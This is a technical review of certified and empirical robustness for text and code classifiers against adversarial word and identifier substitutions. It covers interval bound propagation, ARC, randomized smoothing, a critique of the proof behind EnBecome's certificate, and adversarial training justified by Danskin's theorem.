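In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues draw a box around the embeddings of the words that may replace each other, using the lowest and highest value among those words in each coordinate. If three words have embeddings (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the box runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 3 in the second. It also contains points such as (2, 3) that match no word. Every word in a text gets its own box, so a single calculation covers all combinations of substitutions, of which the median film review in their data has 10^31.

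They also derived ranges for the operations in attention. When two values are multiplied, the minimum and maximum of the result are among the four products of their ranges' endpoints. A softmax weight is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. IBP can therefore handle attention directly, unlike integer programming.

The attacker in their experiments could replace each word with one of up to eight similar words. Their convolutional network, which judged whether film reviews were positive, gave these results:

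| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy guaranteed by IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random augmentation, four copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% with ordinary training to 81% with IBP. The IBP-trained network scored only 86% on its training reviews, so it was underfitting.

Random augmentation came much closer to IBP on a task with shorter texts, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With an attention model, it reached 70.8% under attack, compared with 73.7% for IBP. These results show that IBP beats random augmentation when there are very many combinations of substitutions. Jia and colleagues did not test whether it also beats training on deliberately harmful substitutions, because searching for them at every step would have been too slow.

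The researchers also added a trainable layer that transforms each embedding before the box is drawn, so that training can move similar words closer together. Without this layer, no convolutional network got above 52.2% guaranteed accuracy on the development data.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the number of substitutions in a text to δ. It uses a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a given set of points, because a box would allow every word to change at once and so be larger than necessary. The points are the original text and every text with a single substitution, each of the latter moved δ times as far from the original.

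This region contains every text with up to δ substitutions. Suppose three substitutions shift the embeddings by A, B and C. Their combined shift, A + B + C, is the average of 3A, 3B and 3C, so it lies inside the hull of those three points. The method needs only one point per single substitution. In their data on single sentences from film reviews, a sentence had at most 206 variants with one typing error but up to 1,436,026 with three or fewer.

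That number is still small enough for a computer to try every variant, so Huang and colleagues could measure the exact worst case. They compared IBP with random augmentation and with training on attacks found anew at each step, allowing up to three typing errors or three synonyms:

| Training | Typing errors: under attack | Typing errors: every variant | Synonyms: under attack | Synonyms: every variant |
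|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random augmentation | 37.8% | 13.7% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| On attacks | 74.9% | 25.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| IBP | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

With typing errors, training on attacks seemed to work until the exhaustive search found failures that the attack had missed, such as one caused by changing "seen" to "sern". With synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, the attack found nearly all the failures. Training on it was almost as good as IBP and gave higher accuracy on unaltered sentences (85.0% compared with 81.7%). The advantage of a guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well the attack used in training covers the possible edits.

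These experiments used small networks. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow ones and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. Among the models Jia and colleagues trained on film reviews, a recurrent network had the weakest guarantee, at 63.0%. Such a network processes a text word by word and so applies many operations in sequence. Programs are often much longer than film reviews.

### Certified training in 2026

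Recent work on certified training still mostly uses image classifiers. It reports clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed shift changes the answer.

The leading methods no longer minimise a strict upper bound. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a mixture:

(1 − α)·(loss on attacked images) + α·(IBP loss)

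The mixture combines a lower bound on the worst-case loss with an upper bound, so it guarantees nothing during training. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN provides the guarantee afterwards. Another method, SABR, applies IBP to a small box near an adversarial image instead of to the whole range of shifts.

Melis and colleagues developed a variant called AD-CERT, which starts from a "teacher" network trained on attacks. A second network of the same design learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while the IBP loss keeps its ranges narrow. They tested it on MNIST, on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes:

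| Data and largest shift | Teacher: clean | Teacher: under attack | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: under attack | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

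The certified accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack, so the guarantees are fairly tight. The verifier couldn't complete a proof for the teachers on any of the first ten images tested, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The loss of clean accuracy is still large. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT lost 9.5 points at the smaller shift and almost 20 at the larger one, where it misclassified nearly half of the unaltered photographs. The teachers had already lost accuracy by training on attacks. The best ordinary networks, which have different designs, exceed 95% on CIFAR-10.

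Progress has also been slower than a list of new methods suggests. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned four existing methods with the same automated search, using 300 trials per benchmark. The search looked for a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy for each method. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy, up from 27.73% in an earlier benchmark study. This is also higher than AD-CERT's 28.19%, so a better-tuned existing method outperformed the new one.

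On CIFAR-10 with shifts of 8/255, plain IBP, the method from 2018, reached 35.35% certified accuracy. AD-CERT's 35.84% is only half a point higher, although its clean accuracy is almost three points better. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, reaches 40.39%. The newer methods have a clear advantage at 2/255, where plain IBP reached only 55.99% even after tuning.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose them using separate images on CIFAR-10, the results were worse in almost every case.

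Tighter bounds don't reliably lead to better training. Melis and colleagues report that methods based on tighter relaxations generally do worse than IBP, and they cite evidence that the resulting loss is less smooth and harder to minimise. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds at the output, reached 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, five points more than plain IBP, but was slightly behind at 8/255.

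The time a training step takes is not the main obstacle. Melis and colleagues put an IBP step at 2T, where T is the time for an ordinary step, and a step of training on attacks at (M + 1)T, where M is the number of attack steps. Methods that combine the two take about (M + 2)T. AD-CERT used eight attack steps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so each training step took roughly ten times as long as an ordinary one. Training took about seven hours on part of one graphics processor, and verifying the test images took another three days. For text, Jia and colleagues found that a pass through the data took two to four times as long with IBP as without it.

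### Limits of interval arithmetic

Better training may not remove the loss of accuracy entirely, because some robust classifiers have no version that IBP can verify. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this for very simple data.

Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1. The network must give the right label everywhere within a distance α of each point. For any α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer allows IBP to prove this for at least 2/α + 5 points. With α = 0.5, nine points are too many, even though neighbouring regions are 1 apart. Networks with one hidden layer can classify such points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval proof.

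Mirman and colleagues prove that three points on a line are enough to make IBP fail for ReLU networks of any depth or layout. The theorem requires a proof for every interval inside each label's region, however close to the boundary, so it doesn't rule out guarantees that stop short of the boundary. They also cite earlier proofs that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate a wide class of functions.

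They argue that their theorems explain why provably robust networks remain so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The theorems show that requiring an interval proof restricts which classifiers are available. But the theorems concern points on a line and don't estimate how much this restriction reduces accuracy on photographs or text, so better training methods could still close part of the gap.

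## Guarantees for code models: obstacles to bounds and the use of random smoothing

Certified training is hard to extend from small text classifiers to programs, because renaming a variable is a different kind of edit from replacing a word, and inserting code shifts everything after it.

### Why bounds fit programs badly

A renaming gives every occurrence of a variable the same new name, but a separate box around each occurrence allows the names to differ. If a variable occurs 12 times and has 1,000 candidate names, renaming can produce only 1,000 programs. The boxes cover all 1,000^12, or 10^36, combinations of names, and nearly all of these are broken programs that use undeclared variables.

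The loss matters because a code model has to detect when two positions hold the same variable. For example, a unit might subtract one coordinate of the embedding at the first occurrence from the same coordinate at the second. The result is 0 under any real renaming, but if the coordinate can lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2.

The convex hull that Huang and colleagues use for text could preserve the link between a variable's occurrences for one layer. Each corner of the hull would be the whole program with one variable renamed throughout, and the first layer's bounds would be its lowest and highest values over those corners. The subtraction would then give exactly 0. However, this only helps if the first layer combines distant positions. A transformer's first step processes each token separately, so the ranges of two occurrences are already independent by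 the time attention compares them. Linear bounds could preserve the link through later layers, but they take longer to compute.

Inserted code causes a different problem. If an attacker adds one token near the top of a function, token 40 becomes token 41, and the box at position 41 has to contain both of the original tokens 40 and 41. If the attacker may add up to five tokens, the box at each later position has to cover six of the original tokens, even though the code there hasn't changed.

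The range of possible names is also much wider than a list of synonyms. Huang and colleagues suspected that IBP failed on ordinary text classifiers partly because the embeddings of interchangeable words were far apart. When they used embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples. This fix isn't available for variable names, because an attacker can choose almost any word.

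Wide ranges do no harm where a model can ignore them. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to tell whether the first and last words of a short sequence matched. The words in between had no bearing on the answer, and the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences even though the attacker could replace each of those words with anything in the vocabulary. In code, names are often useful evidence, but a model that is robust to every possible renaming has to give the same answer whatever the names are, however tight the bounds.

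Developers could get the same guarantee without any training by replacing all names with numbered placeholders before the model reads the program. But the model would then lose the information in the names, which helped GPT-4o-mini in the test by Shen and colleagues. A guarantee for a model that uses names therefore has to limit how many names the attacker can change, or what the attacker can change them to.

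Transformers make bound propagation harder. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists the dependence between positions among the difficulties of verifying self-attention. A wide range at one renamed variable can widen the ranges at every other token in the next layer, and CodeBERT has 12 layers. For an input of 512 tokens, every attention head also needs a range for each of the 262,144 pairs of positions.

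Long sequences are a particular problem for networks that process them step by step. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies models that read text in images. In models that predict characters one after another, the loss of precision builds up as the text gets longer. A transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel avoids this buildup.

Code generators write one token after another, so they face the same build-up. Each token also has its own margin to bound. If all of those margins stay positive under every allowed edit, the output of a generator that always picks the highest-scoring token stays the same. This condition is hard to meet, since only about 37% of 100-token outputs would pass if each token had an independent 99% chance of certification. It is also often the wrong condition, because a correct completion has to use the new name if the attacker renames `total` to `amount`, and many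 different programs can be correct answers to the same request.

### Certificates for programmable edits

The closest work on insertions and deletions comes from text classification. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines a small language for describing the edits an attacker may make. Each edit has a rule for where it applies, a rule for what replaces the matching words, and a limit on how often it can occur. For example, an attacker might be allowed to delete up to two words such as "the" and replace up to two others with synonyms.

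Their training method, A3T, avoids the length problem by searching for harmful insertions and deletions, then using intervals to cover the substitutions on each altered text it finds. The resulting loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case, so A3T can't provide certificates, but it did make models more robust. With deletions, duplicated words and synonyms all allowed, a film-review classifier trained on attacks got 51.0% of sentences right under every possible combination of edits, compared with 59.8% for one trained with the best version of A3T. The A3T classifier was less accurate on unaltered sentences, at 77.7% compared with 81.2%.

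A year later, the same researchers introduced ARC, a method for certifying LSTMs against these edits, in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021). As an LSTM reads, it keeps a list of numbers, called its state, that summarises the text so far. ARC groups partly read texts by how much of the original they cover and which edits they already contain.

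Suppose a text starts with "to the movie" and the attacker may delete one of the first two words. If the attacker does, the LSTM has read only "to" or "the" before it reaches "movie". ARC computes a box that contains both resulting states and continues from that box to "movie". It doesn't need a box containing every word that could appear at a given position, so a change in length doesn't by itself loosen the bounds. For a fixed limit on edits, the computation grows linearly with the length of the text.

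On single sentences from film reviews, Zhang and colleagues could also check every variant by brute force. The attacker could make up to two edits of each kind:

| Training | Deletions and synonyms: every variant | Deletions and synonyms: certified | Duplications and synonyms: every variant | Duplications and synonyms: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 4.6% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| Random augmentation | 74.4% | 5.5% | 61.5% | 0.3% |
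| On attacks | 74.6% | 4.3% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC | 77.0% | 72.5% | 64.0% | 55.4% |

ARC's advantage in certified accuracy is very large, but its advantage in actual robustness over training on attacks is only two or three points. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 84.6% with ordinary training to 82.5% and 80.2%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to five duplications and five synonyms, which allows up to about 10^10 variants of a sentence, ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set.

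ARC also works on Tree-LSTMs, which read a tree instead of a sequence. This is promising for code because programs have syntax trees, but the guarantees were weaker. On a five-label task that allowed word deletions and synonym substitutions, ARC certified 30.9% of sentences, while the model actually withstood every variant for 41.9%.

Some edits to programs fit this framework. Inserting dead code from a fixed list of snippets replaces one token, such as an opening brace, with that token and a snippet. Consistent renaming doesn't fit, because the framework applies each edit to one stretch of text independently. Renaming a variable that occurs 12 times would take 12 separate substitutions, and the bound would have to cover every mixture of old and new names. ARC is also designed for recurrent networks rather than transformers.

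### Certificates for inputs of any length

Some recurrent networks avoid the build-up of errors over long inputs. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, worked out which ones. They studied layers that update each number h in their state by the rule

new h = a·h + u

where a is a decay rate and u is the new information from the current token. In Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, a always lies between 0 and 1 and neither a nor u depends on the old state.

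Interval bounds are exact for this rule. If h lies between 2 and 4, a is 0.5, and u lies between 0 and 1, the new h can take every value between 1 and 3 and no others. Given the ranges for a and u, repeating the step any number of times adds no slack. Any looseness in those ranges comes from the rest of the network.

Interval bounds are looser under other update rules. If a step rotates a pair of numbers, the rotated box no longer lines up with the axes, so interval arithmetic replaces it with a larger box that does. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which every step shrinks the true state by about 15% but enlarges the box by 20%. After 100 steps, the box's half-width is about 200 million times the size of the input perturbation, while every true state is less than five times the size of the perturbation.

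| Type of layer | How well intervals follow it over time |
|---|---|
| Mamba, S4D with real decay rates, minGRU | No slack from the repeated update |
| S4D with complex decay rates | Boxes can grow without limit, but discs work |
| LSTM, GRU | Boxes can grow although the true states converge |

For stacks of layers in the first row, Xie and Alanwar derived certificates whose computing time doesn't depend on the length of the context. They tested them on film reviews preceded by a neutral passage that could be repeated any number of times. The attacker could replace each word with one of up to eight similar words, making different choices in each repetition. The best minGRU-type models classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, a certificate covered every number of repetitions, 2.8 percentage points less than for the review alone. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates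 in the same test, but two of the three training runs ended with accuracy below 78% on unaltered reviews.

These guarantees cover a particular repeated passage, not any text an attacker might insert. When Xie and Alanwar allowed contexts of any length made of a single repeated token, they certified 75.7% of reviews for the minGRU-type models and 85.5% for Mamba. With a choice of 8 tokens, they certified none. Models trained in the ordinary way had no certificates under word substitution.

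The networks had two layers of width 64, and the best ones had a built-in limit on how long they could retain information. After 4,096 further tokens, they retained no detectable trace of the review. A code model with such a limit could lose information about a declaration near the top of a long file. The method removes the obstacle of length for some architectures, but it does not help with consistent renaming because it treats the words at different positions as independent.

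### Guarantees by majority vote

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee comes from this vote rather than from bounds on the values inside the network. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the copies of the original input and of the attacked input are much the same, so each answer's share of the vote can't change much.

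Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a version for attackers who may change a few features of the input by any amount. Each copy retains k of the d features, chosen at random, and masks the others with a symbol that means "no information". If the attacker has changed r features, the chance that a copy retains at least one of them is

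Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. When a copy retains none of the changed features, the original and the attacked input produce exactly the same copy, and the classifier has to give it the same answer. The two inputs can therefore only differ on a fraction Δ of the copies, so no label's share of the vote can move by more than Δ. If the winning label has more than 0.5 + Δ, it wins after the attack too.

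Levine and Feizi retained only 45 of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. If an attacker changes eight pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so a vote share above 0.88 guarantees the answer. The smoothed classifier was about 97% accurate, and for the median image they could guarantee the answer against any change to eight pixels. They trained the underlying network on masked images, which is important because ordinary training doesn't include images with 94% of their pixels missing.

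Much of random smoothing suits code. If one random choice covers all occurrences of an identifier (a name in the program), consistent renaming counts as a single change. The new name can be anything, because the proof doesn't use the distance between names. The network can be of any type or depth, because the method needs only its outputs. Smoothing can also certify more inputs than interval methods. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with SAFER, a smoothing method for synonyms, on the same film-review model. SAFER certified 86.7% of the reviews against two substitutions, and ARC certified 79.6%.

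Random smoothing has two drawbacks. The vote share is an estimate from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Running the model on many copies of the input also takes time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness.

### EnBecome

In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (March 2026) presented EnBecome, a smoothing method for code that they believe is the first to certify the robustness of neural code models. By default, it makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy it selects 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, so that `env` might become `enQv`. All occurrences of an identifier change in the same way. The model classifies each copy, and the majority label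 becomes the prediction. EnBecome needs no training or access to the model's weights.

They tested it with CodeBERT on two tasks, detecting defects and detecting clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. Two of the attacks, MHM and ALERT, rename identifiers, while CODA also targets the program's structure. For comparison they included two defences that require further training: RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles, and SPACE, which trains on harmful changes to the embeddings. These are the shares of adversarial programs that the model got wrong:

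| Task | Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | EnBecome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| Defect detection | ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| Defect detection | CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection | CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

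EnBecome had the lowest rate in every row. For clone detection, it averaged 1.33% and RoPGen averaged 5.54%. (The paper prints 3.52% for RoPGen, which doesn't match its rows.) Accuracy on unaltered programs rose from 61.86% to 62.15% for defect detection and stayed at 96.72% for clone detection.

Adversarial names seem to be fragile, since a few random characters are often enough to undo their effect. Han and colleagues found that the model correctly classified most of the randomly edited copies of adversarial programs. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 made no real difference to the success of ALERT. However, they describe no attack designed to defeat the vote. An attacker who knew about the random edits could look for names that still mislead the model after those edits, and might do much better.

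The results for larger models are weaker. ALERT's success rate fell from 86.54% to 30.04% against StarCoder and from 68.74% to 28.65% against CodeLlama. The task has only two possible answers, and both models were right on only about half of the unaltered programs, so there was little correct behaviour to protect.

EnBecome took 0.724 seconds per example for defect detection and 1.535 seconds for clone detection, while models trained with RoPGen or SPACE took between 0.010 and 0.016 seconds. EnBecome also took about 1.3 seconds per example to make the copies. Han and colleagues list this as preparation time, but unlike training, it has to be repeated for every new program.

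### The certificate and its proof

For each program, EnBecome also reports a certified radius, the number of identifiers that an attacker can supposedly change without affecting the vote. The radius averaged 1.63 for defect detection, where programs had 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they had 8.20.

The theorem behind these figures adapts Levine and Feizi's. Suppose a program has h identifiers, a copy retains k of them, and the attacker changes up to r. Let β be the chance that a copy retains at least one changed identifier:

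β = 1 − C(h − r, k)/C(h, k)

EnBecome estimates a lower limit p_low and an upper limit p_high for the correct label's share of the vote. According to the theorem, the program is safe against r changes if

p_low − β·p_high > 0.5

The method description uses k for the number of identifiers that EnBecome edits, but the proof uses k for the number left unchanged. The reported radii are possible only under the proof's definition. If a program has seven identifiers and k is 6, β is already 6/7 for a single change, and even a unanimous vote fails the test.

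The meaning of the radius is similarly inconsistent. In the abstract, the guarantee covers changes to "no more than 1.63 identifiers". In the explanation of the algorithm, it covers fewer than r changes, because the search stops at the first r that fails the test. Under the second definition, a reported radius of 2 covers only one changed identifier.

These slips are easy to fix, but the proof also has two real gaps. It assumes that when a copy retains none of the changed identifiers, the original program and the attacked one produce identical copies. This is true of masking, which removes the name completely, but EnBecome only edits characters, so most of the attacker's name can survive. If the attacker renames `env` to `temporaryBufferIndex`, one program's copy may contain `enQv` and the other's `temporaryBuffXrIndex`. The model can tell these copies apart and may answer differently.

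An artificial model shows that the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a detector calls a function faulty whenever one of its names has more than eight characters, and the function has seven names of at most four characters each. Han and colleagues tested editing rates from 0.3 to 1. At a rate of 0.3, a short name receives one or two edits and stays short, so the detector calls every copy sound. With one identifier retained, this unanimous vote is safe against three changes by the formula. But if an attacker renames one variable to `temporaryBufferIndex`, which has 20 characters, about six edits leave it with at least 14, so the detector calls every copy faulty and one change has reversed the entire vote. No real detector is this crude, but the theorem makes no assumptions about the model, so it should hold for this one.

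The second gap would remain even with masking. At one step, the proof requires a bound on the probability that both the model gives the correct label and the copy retains a changed identifier. The proof multiplies the two probabilities as if the events were independent, but they may well not be, because a sensible attacker changes the names that the model relies on.

Take a program with seven identifiers, mask six at random in each copy, and suppose the attacker changes two. Then β is 2/7. If there are enough copies for sampling error to be negligible, both limits equal the true vote share p, and the two rules give different thresholds:

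| Rule | Condition | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| EnBecome's formula | p − (2/7)·p > 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Levine and Feizi's bound | p − 2/7 > 0.5 | 0.79 |

A vote share between these thresholds can receive a false certificate. Suppose the model gives the correct label when the copy retains any of five particular names and the wrong label when it retains either of the other two. The correct label's vote share is 5/7, or 0.71, so EnBecome's formula certifies the prediction as safe against two changes. If an attacker replaces two of the five helpful names with misleading ones, that share falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and the correct label loses the vote.

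The multiplication may come from earlier work on text. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, smoothed text classifiers by masking words. *MaskPure* (2024) follows their procedure, but uses the overall chance of a correct answer to approximate the chance of a correct answer when a changed word is left unmasked. This approximation has the same effect as multiplying the two chances, and it makes the result an estimate rather than a certificate.

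So the reported radius of 1.63 is not a proven guarantee. The measured attack success rates don't depend on the proof, so they are still good evidence that voting helps against these three attacks.

### What masking would repair

Replacing the selected names with placeholders would close the first gap. Each placeholder should depend only on which identifier it replaces, for example on its order of appearance, and not on the old name or its length. Numbering the placeholders would keep different variables distinct, so the program would still work. Random names would also do if they were chosen independently of the old names. If Levine and Feizi's bound also replaced the multiplication, the certificate would hold against changes to existing identifiers, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

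The model would have to work with very few names. For a program with seven identifiers, these are the vote shares that the corrected certificate needs:

| Names retained | Against one change | Against two changes | Against three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.93 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 or more | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

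The method has to mask six of the seven names to guarantee anything against two changes. News articles tolerate masking better because they contain many more words and much repetition. *MaskPure* lists results for Zeng and colleagues' method on sorting news articles by topic. Raising the share of masked words from 40% to 90% lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 91.1% and raised the median number of word changes the method could withstand from one to five. Those figures rely on the approximation described above, so the guaranteed numbers may be lower.

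*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, where the documents also contain many redundant words. A short function has fewer redundant tokens, so masking could considerably reduce a code model's accuracy. Training on masked programs, as Levine and Feizi did with images, would probably recover some of that accuracy, but EnBecome would then no longer be training-free.

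Even a corrected certificate would cover only renaming. Inserted code can add new identifiers and new statements, and masking the old names hides neither. EnBecome did well against CODA in the tests, but its theorem doesn't cover the structural part of that attack.

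## Training on perturbed programs: its forms and how the programs are found

Training on perturbed programs avoids most of the obstacles to computing bounds and certificates. Consistent renaming, inserted code and deep transformers cause no special difficulty, because developers train the model on an altered program as they would on any other. However, this training doesn't guarantee robustness, and the result depends on which altered programs developers choose.

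### Three practices that share a name

Researchers use the terms "augmentation" and "adversarial training" loosely. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, names "adversarial training through data augmentation" as the main defence against harmful edits. That phrase could describe any of these practices:

| Practice | Edits used | When developers choose them |
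|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | Random ones | At any time, without consulting the model |
| Fixed adversarial set | Ones that mislead an already trained model | Once, before the defensive training |
| In-loop adversarial training | Ones that raise the loss at the current weights | Repeatedly, as the weights change |

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) separates augmentation from adversarial training in two ways. Augmentation uses a fixed set of examples, while adversarial training generates new ones over many passes through the data. Adversarial training also looks for the examples with the highest loss, which augmentation need not do. By this standard, only in-loop adversarial training approximates the min-max objective, because the maximum depends on the current weights.

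Random augmentation minimises an average over edits instead:

min over w of the average over (x, y) and random x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′, y)

A rare failure hardly affects this average. If only one name in 5,000 misleads the model, random renaming finds it about once in 5,000 tries. But if half of all names mislead the model, randomly renamed copies will probably work almost as well as a search.

The programs in a fixed adversarial set were harmful to an earlier set of weights and may not be the most harmful ones for the new weights. Yang and colleagues describe three ways to use such a set. In direct mixing, developers add the programs to the training data and train as usual. In adversarial fine-tuning, they train a finished model further on the harmful programs. With a composite loss, they add the loss on ordinary programs to the loss on harmful ones, which helps preserve accuracy on ordinary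 programs.

Some methods fall between training on a fixed set of adversarial programs and searching for new ones at every step. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes one, CARROT, which adds adversarial programs periodically.

Running new searches for perturbed programs takes time. Yang and colleagues list heavy computation and lower accuracy on ordinary programs as side effects of adversarial training but not of augmentation. Poor transformations can undermine any of these practices. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that the training data may drift away from real code, or that the model may learn to resist only the kinds of edit it has seen.

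### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

In-loop training searches for a harmful perturbation of each example in a small batch, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed examples. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, many developers also include some of the loss on the original examples, which slightly improves accuracy on unperturbed examples. They often start each search from a random point so that the network can't learn to be flat only at the search's usual starting points.

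Danskin's theorem justifies this step because it equates the gradient of the worst-case loss with the ordinary gradient on the worst program. To state it exactly, write the worst-case loss on one program as

F(w) = max over x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′, y)

and let x* be the program that reaches this maximum at the current weights. If no other program ties with it, then, under the theorem's conditions,

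∇F(w) = ∇L(w, x*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to w, and x* stays fixed on the right-hand side. Since x* depends on the weights, one might expect to need an extra term for how x* changes, but there isn't one.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general version that also covers ties:

∂F(w) = conv{ ∂L(w, x′, y) : x′ in S*(w) }

Here S*(w) contains every program tied for the highest loss. The symbol ∂ denotes the set of subgradients, which extend gradients to functions with kinks, and conv adds all weighted averages of those subgradients. This version requires the loss to be convex in the weights and continuous in the perturbation. It also requires the set of perturbations to be compact, which for pixel shifts means closed and bounded.

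A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this version doesn't strictly apply. Another version instead requires the gradient to exist and vary continuously. ReLU networks violate this requirement only at their kinks, which usually causes little trouble in practice.

### The theoretical case for discrete edits

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) present a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against discrete edits as their main contribution to defence. Yang and colleagues credit them with verifying that Danskin's theorem, which is used for continuous pixel shifts, still holds for source code. This isn't obvious, because edits to programs are discrete.

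The argument is short if S(x) is finite. A finite set is compact, and the loss is automatically continuous in the perturbation when the programs are isolated points. Suppose the worst program has a loss of 1.2 and the next worst has a loss of 1.0. A small enough change to the weights can't reverse their order. Near the current weights, the worst-case loss therefore equals the loss on the worst program and has the same gradient.

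This reasoning assumes that S(x) is finite, which requires limits on the length of names and the amount of code an attacker can insert. Without those limits, the loss might keep rising as the program grows, in which case there would be no worst program. The reasoning also assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights, that every edit preserves the correct label, and that the search finds the true maximum. Because the programs form a discrete set rather than a continuous range, the theorem's conditions are easier to meet, but the search is harder.

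Even an exact gradient gives only the best direction from the current weights. The loss isn't convex, so repeated steps may settle on weights far from the best available.

Gao, Wang and Wang also built a practical defence, EverI. According to *Security of Language Models for Code*, it trains on the highest-loss program that repeated transformations can produce, and otherwise relies on a wider and deeper search tree. Gao, Wang and Wang report that their training improved every model they evaluated by the widest margin, against both earlier attacks and their own stronger attack. The models they attacked included code2vec and CodeBERT.

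### What an incomplete search misses

If the search can rename only one variable in the toy classifier, the lowest margin it can find is 1.5, at a = 1 and b = 0 or at a = 0 and b = −1. The true minimum is 0.5, which requires renaming both variables. The error does no harm here because the true minimum is still positive, so no allowed renaming changes the model's prediction.

If the constant in the margin falls from 2.5 to 1.5, every margin falls by 1. The search then finds a lowest margin of 0.5, but the true minimum is −0.5, so the search misses a real failure. Training uses a loss of 0.47, while the worst-case loss is 0.97.

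The gradient is wrong as well. With the new constant, the margin is 1.5 − 2s − d, where s and d are the outputs of the two hidden units. These are one of the renamings that the search can find and the two worst ones:

| Names | s | d | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 (found) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 1, b = −1 (missed) | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| a = 1, b = 1 (missed) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose training can change only the weights on s and d, which start at 2 and 1. Since s is 0 in every case the search can reach, training on those cases reduces only the weight on d. If that weight falls to zero, the lowest margin the search can find rises to 1.5, so the training appears to have worked, but the margin at a = b = 1 is still −0.5.

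Danskin's theorem needs the exact maximum because a program with a lower loss can have a gradient that affects different weights. The loss on that program is also only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the worst-case loss.

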